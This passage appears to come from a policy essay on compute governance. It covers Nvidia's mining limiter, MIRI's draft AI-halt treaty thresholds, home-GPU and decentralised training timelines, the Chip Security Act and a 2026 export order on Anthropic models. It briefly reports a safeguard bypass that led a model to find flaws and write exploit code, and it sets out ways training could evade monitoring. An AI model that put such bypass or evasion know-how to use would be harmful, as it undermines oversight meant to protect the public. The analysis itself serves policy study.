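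TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* describes the early, partial workarounds. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) report the later ones, both relying on NiceHash's own claims.

The limiter reduced mining speed on many cards for about three-quarters of the time that it mattered, although people usually count it as a failure. The first claim of full speed came nearly a year after the repaired cards. The limit became pointless in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a method that needed no mining.

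It is unclear whether the limit got more cards to gamers. Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that nearly all its desktop gaming cards of that generation now had the limit, but that it could not tell clearly how much mining affected demand. Nvidia's motives were also mixed. According to an order by the SEC, the American financial regulator, its managers had wanted during an earlier boom both to protect the supply for gamers and to profit from miners.

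The limiter was much weaker than the lock on the Xbox One, probably for three reasons. An Xbox runs only software that Microsoft has signed, whereas Nvidia's card sat in an ordinary PC whose owner controlled all the other software, so the card had to detect one forbidden calculation among everything the owner might run. Nvidia also couldn't use updates or online checks against miners, because they needed nothing more from the company once they had a working driver. Finally, miners could earn money every day by breaking the limit.

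### What survives of Doctorow's claim

Doctorow was right that nobody can make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one. The locks that worked all controlled the whole machine. Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining left the rest of the machine unrestricted, so its driver had to check what the graphics card was calculating. A similar limit on AI training would be harder to build, because training shares most of its arithmetic with games, while Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation that games never perform.

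His prediction that such controls turn into surveillance is only partly right. A console can check a program's signature without reporting what its owner is doing. Surveillance becomes necessary when a rule forbids a use instead of requiring approval for each program, because someone or something then has to check what the device is being used for.

He was wrong that the controls would be wholly ineffective. Some locks held for years against skilled people, and even weak ones limited what most owners did. But the companies that made those locks were protecting their own income. A company that sells graphics cards has the opposite interest, since a card that can do more is worth more to its customers. A government that wanted to lock home computers against AI training would have to require manufacturers by law to install the lock and keep repairing it for years, and wait for people to replace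 the unlocked machines they already own.

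## 2023–2026: AI training thresholds that fall towards home computers

One of the most detailed plans for halting AI would not restrict home computers, at least at first. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty that would limit large training runs and large groups of chips. Both limits were well above what an ordinary household could reach in 2025. But they would have to fall every year unless governments could also stop researchers from finding better ways to train AI.

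### The draft agreement

The treaty's aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical body under them would check that members obeyed. These are its main limits:

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
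| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Holding AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Only in a registered facility open to inspectors |

The technical body could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited computation instead and deliberately set the limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models, and many have public weights that no treaty could recall.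 The limit on further training is lower, to stop anyone from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

The limit on chips backs up the limit on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed, someone with sixteen unregistered H100s could enter the monitored range at 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. It also says that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit of sixteen is equivalent to roughly 50 to 160 home computers. A family with a few gaming PCs is far below that, but the draft does count home machines if their owners put enough of them together, because MIRI found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

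Inspectors would struggle to enforce even this limit of sixteen chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose sixteen partly because a lower limit would be even less practical, though they say the technical body might have to reduce it to eight.

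### Why the limits would have to fall

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take about 3.3 × 10²³ next year and 1.1 × 10²³ the year after. If the ban stayed at 10²⁴, developers could legally train better models every year.

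The limit on chips would have to fall just as fast. It would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and about 0.6 after three. After three and a half to five years, it would reach a third to a tenth of an H100, which MIRI compares to the power of an ordinary home computer.

Scher and colleagues accept that the trend leads here. They want to stop it rather than monitor home computers, which they think would be wrong and perhaps impossible.

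Export limits on fast computers rose in the 1990s as home machines improved, but a halt to AI training would have to lower its limits as training methods improved. Lowering limits is much harder politically than raising them, because each reduction bans something people could lawfully do before, while an increase pleases manufacturers and their customers.

The draft treaty has a procedure for lowering limits quickly. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The two governments would therefore have to keep agreeing on cuts as long as methods kept improving.

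### When a home computer could reach the ban

We can estimate how long this would take. Let *C* be the computation that a given ability requires today, *c* the computation that a home computer can perform in a year, and *r* the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years the requirement is *C*/*r*ᵗ. It equals *c* when

*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) ÷ ln(*r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The ban, at 10²⁴, is about 317 times as high. The logarithm of 317 is 5.76 and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so at threefold progress the gap closes in 5.2 years.

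The table shows the result for other rates and starting points. The rate could be sixfold a year if methods improve faster than Ho and colleagues estimated, or if methods improve threefold a year while home cards double in speed every year.

| Computation needed today | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the ban) | 5.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.3 years | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
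| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.4 years | 5.8 years | 4.5 years |

The assumed speed is reasonable for a good home card. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses, so a machine with a tenth to a third of its capacity can perform 99 to 330 trillion. Real training runs achieve perhaps 30 to 50% of the maximum. The strongest of these machines would therefore sustain 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or somewhat more, and the weakest about a third of that. An error in the assumed speed has a limited effect on the timing. With threefold progress a year, a card with a third of the speed reaches the same point one year later, and a laptop a hundred times slower reaches it about four years later.

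The differences between the table's rows matter more. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current methods. So in 5.2 years a home card could train a model that the treaty forbids today, though that model may not be dangerous. If danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be more than nine years before a home card could train a dangerous model. The treaty's limit is so cautious because nobody knows where danger begins.

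Households would also be among the last to be able to train a banned model. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without registering, can already perform half of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, about eight months of progress would let the owner of those chips train the forbidden model in a year. Governments would therefore have to tighten the rules for companies, universities and very rich hobbyists years before they had to consider gaming PCs.

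Starting from an existing model would be quicker. The treaty allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on older models, which would take the card in the example about 32 years. If methods for further training also improved threefold a year, then after about three years the card could achieve in one year of training what 10²³ FLOP achieves with today's methods. The card's owner would still need to fit the model into memory.

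### What the estimate leaves out

Home computers are also short of memory. Developers often use about twenty tokens of text for each weight in a model, so a run of 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP would train about five billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The standard method needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 80 gigabytes in total, because it stores the latest adjustments and running averages of earlier ones as well as the weights themselves. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, but the RTX 5080, a recent gaming card, has 16, and the more expensive RTX 5090 has 32. The owner could keep some of the numbers in the computer's main memory or store them less precisely, though this would make training slower or the model somewhat worse. The shortage would probably delay training at home rather than prevent it.

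Better data also reduces the computation needed for training. If that data is text that a larger model wrote or selected, someone training a model at home needs the text too, or access to the larger model.

The formula also covers only one successful run by someone who already knows the method. Finding a good method takes many failed attempts. If these used nine times as much computation as the final run, the total would be ten times as large, which would add about two years at threefold progress per year. But only one group has to do the experiments. If it publishes the method, everyone else can copy it freely, as people copied PGP.

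Progress can be faster or slower than the average rate suggests. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could bring the date forward with little warning. Scher and colleagues fear such jumps more than steady progress, because steady progress would give governments time to see the treaty weakening. They also think there is plenty of room for improvement, because current AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things.

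However, a method that saves a lot of computing in a data centre may save little on a gaming card, because some improvements matter more as training runs grow. Suppose a new design cuts the computing needed for a very large run sevenfold, but for a small one only twofold. An average gain measured on large runs would then make home computers look much closer to the ban than they are. That average would still be a good guide to what someone could do with hidden data-centre chips, so this uncertainty is more reassuring about households than about the treaty as a whole.

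The largest uncertainty is whether progress would continue during a halt. Companies have found better methods by employing thousands of researchers and giving them enormous numbers of chips, and a halt would take away much of both. If progress slowed from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the gap between the home card and 10²⁴ FLOP would take 14 years to close instead of five. At 1.1-fold, it would take 60. Slowing research would therefore delay the closing of the gap far more than any plausible change to the starting threshold would.

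### Restricting research

This is why the treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They see no alternative if the halt is to last for decades. The restrictions would cover:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, including decentralised training
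- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for those chips

The technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. It could later extend the restrictions to consumer hardware that trained AI efficiently, if that hardware made the treaty harder to verify. Governments could try to keep home computers from becoming dangerous by restricting chip designers, without inspecting homes. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

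Developers could use only methods on an approved list for training runs in the monitored range. Inspectors would read the code before training began, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues cite precedents that include rules on nuclear secrets and the American export controls on cryptography.

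How well this could work depends on how many people governments have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions, and possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban could probably stop most work by the company staff and conference attendees, because they have employers, careers and reputations to lose. They also need large numbers of chips, which inspectors would monitor.

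The research that would bring dangerous AI to home computers may need much less hardware. A home graphics card could complete an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP in twelve days. The experiment might be illegal, but no inspector would review its code, because a run that small is far below the monitored range. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different kind of AI, and that such a project would be hard to detect. But small experiments are less informative. If a method's value shows only in large runs, someone working alone at home can't easily tell whether the method works.

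The research ban therefore makes the halt much less dependent on controlling home computers. If the ban holds, the threshold may stay out of reach of home computers for decades. But if it only slows research a little, governments will still face the choice Scher and colleagues want to avoid, between inspecting homes and letting the halt fail.

### Training over the internet

The estimates so far are for one home computer, but many owners could pool their machines, as the volunteers who broke DES did. Training, however, requires far more communication between machines than a key search. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews how far engineers have reduced this communication. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. If the machines combined their results after every step,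 as in the standard method, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

The most important reduction in traffic comes from communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The participants then combine their changes and start again from the result. This cuts traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

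Training becomes less efficient as participants are added, because their copies of the model diverge between synchronisations. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extrapolating far beyond eight participants, Epoch estimates that 10,000 would need six times as much computation as a data centre to train an equally good model.

Participants can also send less each time by rounding each number from 32 bits to eight or four, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. They can upload one part of the model while training another. All of these save time on a slow connection, though rounding and leaving out changes can make the model slightly worse.

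The savings make some otherwise impossible projects possible. Prime Intellect's decentralised model INTELLECT-1 has ten billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. With the standard method and two bytes per weight, uploading the results for a model of that size would alone take about 63 years on a home connection of 20 megabits a second. INTELLECT-1's participants communicated only once every hundred steps and sent one byte per weight, which together cut that traffic 200-fold. If the home user did the same, the uploads would take about four months. The actual participants had much faster connections and spent about seven minutes communicating for every 38 minutes of training.

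Each participant in DiLoCo still needs enough memory for a copy of the whole model, so home cards are better suited to another approach, in which each machine holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine. The machines have to communicate frequently, but doubling the width of the layers doubles the data they send and quadruples the calculations they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Pluralis Research, a company that develops this approach, found a way to shrink the messages by up to a hundredfold. It has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on a network of volunteers' machines.

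Volunteers could also help with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights. At two bytes a weight, however, that model fills 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of the best gaming card mentioned above.

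By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Their size had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch doubts that it will do so this decade. The difficulty is finding enough chips rather than connecting them. Epoch compared the existing networks with two much larger ones: Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, and the machines that mine Bitcoin. It concluded that decentralised AI networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Frontier companies have little reason to join them, since they can afford their own, more efficient data centres.

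For a halt, though, whether these networks can exceed the treaty's limits matters more than whether they catch up with the frontier. The largest decentralised run had already used more than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty would allow. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch found, was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, enough to reach that limit in 13 days. Matching that speed would take 9,000 of the home cards in the example, although the largest runs have used purpose-built AI chips.

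Judging by speed alone, volunteers would need about 1,200 home graphics cards to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days. To train a model as good as a data centre could with that much computation, they would need about 6,400, if Epoch's rough estimate of the losses from distributed training is right. DESCHALL, the volunteer project that broke DES, had up to 14,000 computers a day. But nobody had shown that thousands of home cards could together train such a large model. By the rule of twenty tokens per weight, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 90 billion weights, twelve times as many as the one Pluralis trained with volunteers.

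The draft treaty would make such a project illegal. It treats machines that work together over a network as one cluster, so volunteers would need to register once their combined capacity passed sixteen H100-equivalents. An open project would also be easy to find, because it has to advertise for volunteers.

A secret network whose owner controls all the machines would be harder to find. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could evade registration by spreading a forbidden training run over many small groups of hardware. This danger mainly concerns data-centre chips, not gaming cards. MIRI responded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) by adding a second limit to its definition of a cluster. Groups of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in data-centre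 chips, would need to be registered even if their speed was below the original limit.

MIRI argues that other measures would make a large secret network very hard to sustain. Governments would already have tracked down most AI chips, and the many sites would need visits from technicians, any of whom might report the project. These measures depend on the project having staff, premises and a supply of specialised chips, so they would be much less useful against someone training a model on a gaming card bought years earlier. Epoch concludes that decentralised training limits which models governments can regulate by watching large data centres.

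### The dispute over eight GPUs

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's founder and its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for a worldwide halt. It suggests that international monitoring might apply to any group of more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. This threshold became one of the book's best-known details because it sounds so small, given that frontier companies use tens of thousands of such chips and many gamers own a GPU.

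Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible*, reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies are impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy if anyone did. She adds that the proposal makes sense only if one accepts the book's particular claims about superintelligence, including that other AI systems could not monitor or counter it. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book's call for a halt, saying it was extremely unlikely to happen and might do harm if governments carried it out badly.

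Rob Bensinger of MIRI published *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments, one reader suggested that MacAskill had really been objecting to crude measures like "banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". Another called that description a straw man. The book proposed that monitoring begin at eight GPUs, and it meant data-centre chips, which cost about $30,000 each. MacAskill wrote that he did not oppose government monitoring of computing power.

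The commenters then argued about how much better data-centre chips are than consumer chips. The book's online supplement had said that data-centre chips are typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, by which it meant their main processors. A critic objected that the comparison should be with gaming cards, since their owners would run into the limit first. A contributor to the passage partly agreed. He guessed that an H100 is 3 to 300 times better at AI tasks than most laptops, but said that some desktop cards sold for AI come within a factor of three of it. He expected the treaty to control those cards. He thought banning the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

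Both sides had a point. By MIRI's comparison, eight H100s equal about 24 to 80 home computers, so the proposal would not have affected ordinary owners, and those who wanted more chips could have them under supervision. But defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do want to limit what individuals may own. The book's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* answers that charge with "Yes" and says that the authors also want a ban on research. It argues that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone.

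According to the same answer, AI will not always take enormous computing power to build. Gamers have more reason to worry about this than about the limit of eight H100s. If methods kept improving threefold a year, that limit would have to fall below one H100 in less than two years, and below the capacity of a good gaming PC about a year after that.

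## 2024–2026: encryption precedents in disputes over AI chips and models

To enforce a limit on AI chips, inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. American officials already want to know this because smugglers take restricted chips to China. Smugglers took about 140,000 there in 2024, worth $5–7 billion, according to an estimate in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill in Congress on tracking exported chips. (The fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.) Opponents of chip controls cite the Clipper chip as a warning, while opponents of AI model controls cite PGP.

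### Nvidia's comparison with Clipper

In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia wrote that its chips had no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a chip remotely), and never should. It called Clipper a debacle because researchers had found flaws that could allow malicious tampering, the scheme had created central weak points for adversaries to attack, and users had lost confidence in systems with a government backdoor.

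The first reason is historically wrong, because the flaw Blaze found helped callers prevent police from listening in and did not expose anyone's calls. The second reason is sound, because someone could have stolen the escrowed keys. The third is harder to test, because Clipper's price would have put off most buyers anyway.

Nvidia accepted phone features such as remote wiping, arguing that they differ from a kill switch built into a chip because they are optional software under the user's control. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

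Nvidia loses sales when its chips can't go to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the company earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026. It also reports that Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against an earlier bill of his, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. These interests are a reason to check what Nvidia says about technical feasibility, though they do not make it wrong about kill switches.

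### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act reached the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, an online record of the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of that version:

1. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether somebody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination, as far as is practicable.
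2. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The department chooses which kinds to require.
3. Within the same year, the department must also issue a rule on reporting. Its export-control bureau must hear about any chip whose location the mechanism cannot confirm, and about any signs of tampering.
4. The department then has until two years after the bill becomes law to assess stronger mechanisms, and another two years in which it may require them.

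The original draft allowed only 180 days for the first step. Rehman, who supports the bill but has no legal training, thinks the new deadlines are far too long. Rehman also objects that customers could hide the evidence before a periodic audit, and says nuclear inspectors visit at short notice to prevent this. This is a good objection, but it applies only if the department chooses audits.

In July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to add the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed, agreed to it in early December. Eastland's sources said the text had changed very little, but negotiators had not yet published it and the bill was not yet law.

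### How a location check works

CAIS Action Fund's preferred mechanism is a location check based on how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, as in remote attestation, and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's answer comes back after one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip that should be in Singapore but is really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least about 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and its owner could only make the answer slower.

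According to the fund, such checks are accurate to about 50 miles. A busy network can also delay an answer, so a late one does not prove that anyone has smuggled the chip. A prompt answer proves the location only if the private key is still inside the chip. A smuggler who managed to extract the key could put it in a cheap computer at the approved address and take the chip to China.

The fund describes three differences from Clipper:

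- **No new hardware.** Nvidia could add the check to existing chips with a software update, whereas Clipper was a new chip.
- **No access to data.** The check gives a chip's approximate position but nothing about what it is computing.
- **No secret programme.** Companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Clipper used a classified cipher, and government agencies held the keys.

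The second difference matters most, because Clipper's whole purpose was to provide access. As for the first, software is cheaper to install than a new chip but usually easier to remove, as Nvidia found with its limit on cryptocurrency mining. The third protects customers' privacy by relying on companies that earn money from every chip they sell.

### Which objections to Clipper apply

A location check and a kill switch differ from each other as much as either differs from the Clipper chip, so the 1990s objections do not apply equally to both.

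| Objection | Escrowed key | Location check | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exposes private content | Yes, the content of calls | No, only where the chip is | No |
| Thieves could misuse it | They could read messages | They could find sensitive sites | They could shut down data centres |
| Users could evade it | By using another cipher | By faking the chip's answer | By keeping the shutdown command from reaching the chip |
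| Foreign customers might buy elsewhere | Yes, with many alternatives | Yes, with few alternatives | Yes, with a stronger reason to look |

Nvidia's best argument against kill switches is the danger of theft. According to its statement, hospitals use its chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems, so a stolen shutdown command could endanger lives. A stolen escrow key is worse in one respect, because it can permanently expose years of recorded calls, while engineers may be able to restart a chip. The designers of a kill switch could divide control of it between two organisations, as Clipper's designers did with the keys. That would make theft harder, but the two organisations could still agree to misuse it.

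Location checks carry a smaller version of this risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the US government and military would use the same chips as foreign customers. A hacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where those chips were, or even disable them. The likelihood depends on the design. An in-person audit creates no new way into a chip, and software that can only sign a number gives a hacker much less access than software that can switch the chip off.

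The 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under arms-export rules is a closer precedent for the commercial objection than Clipper. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman who voted for the rules regrets the result, because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that the new bills will help Chinese chipmakers in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But the United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so these figures are better evidence about bans than about location checks. CAIS Action Fund expects location checks to increase exports, because officials could allow sales to countries where they now fear smuggling.

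### The argument over kill switches in the bill

CAIS Action Fund says that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch. Under that clause, a manufacturer could still choose to install a kill switch. It is less clear whether the Commerce Department could later ask for one under its power to require stronger mechanisms.

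Opponents also exaggerate. One section of the Senate bill orders officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, but it does not order anyone to implement them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy nevertheless concludes from this section that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch. The section does show that some lawmakers were interested in more than the chips' location. The original House draft, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also told officials to consider mechanisms that would "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use of chips.

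The evidence is against the industry's claim that location checks might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CAIS Action Fund replied that Nvidia itself had described software-based checks as technically feasible and that prototypes already ran on H100s. In November 2026, Newsroom America summarised a report by *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster much the same.

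A few weeks later, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for American government audits. The software is no longer the optional, user-controlled kind that Nvidia defended in 2025, though it may not be a backdoor, since customers know about it.

### The order of June 2026

The dispute over models began with a government order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

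On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence, wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all its customers. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

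Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the evidence. As background, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

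Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including a freely downloadable Chinese one, could write the same code. The company ran these tests itself and wanted its product back, so the tests are not independent evidence. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

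### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence agency in certain countries.

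The law firm Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The second power concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The Commerce Department had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill to give it power over such remote use was still before Congress, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

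Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the department's best reply, which is that access might give away the technology after all. A foreign company could send Fable enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though a programmer can sometimes laboriously work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make the transfer an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable one.

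On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said at a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not need to.

### How the models came back

In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick made an exception for Mythos, allowing Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations. He wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again worldwide on 1 July, about nineteen days after most users had lost it.

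*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on rules for releasing these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

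Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. According to the company's figures, it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models so officials could test the models and their safeguards before release.

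The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. OpenAI initially gave its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, as the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the best process.

### Why PGP is a poor comparison for Fable

Corgea, a software-security company, compared the order with the investigation of Phil Zimmermann and predicted that it would end the same way. It argued that attackers would find other tools and that the order would mostly hurt people who obeyed the law. But it conceded that a restriction on a model is easier to enforce, because the model runs on a company's computers.

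Anthropic's customers never had a copy of Fable. They sent requests to a data centre that stored its weights and received answers. When Anthropic stopped accepting requests, nobody outside the company could run the model. People who downloaded PGP, by contrast, had the whole program, and Zimmermann could not take it back.

The government's power over Fable therefore came from a chokepoint. The government had to send only one letter, and the models were off within a day. But the order was crude, because Americans lost access to the models too.

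The order also could not take back answers customers had already saved, including any a rival had collected for distillation. But distillation is expensive and copies only some of a model's abilities, imperfectly, whereas PGP could be copied exactly for free.

The government lifted the order after Anthropic had made concessions, and kept the right to reimpose it, so the end of the order also does not show that it failed in the way Corgea describes. Some European lawmakers called the ability to cut off access a "kill switch". They saw the episode as proof of American power and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI.

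### Open weights

The closer counterpart to PGP is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Sovereign by necessity* recommends such models to governments as insurance against losing access to American ones. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot withdraw them, even if ordered to.

Whether someone can run a copy of a model at home depends on the model's size. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop. At four bits per weight, a model of that size fills 13.5 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, so it would take 44 of the best gaming cards, with 32 gigabytes each, just to store them. Anyone could download Kimi K3. But while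 PGP ran on almost any PC, most people would have to rent machines in a data centre to use Kimi K3, and a government could put pressure on the data centre.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity* reports the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program, in 41 tasks based on known flaws | 0 tasks | About 20 tasks |
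| Progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

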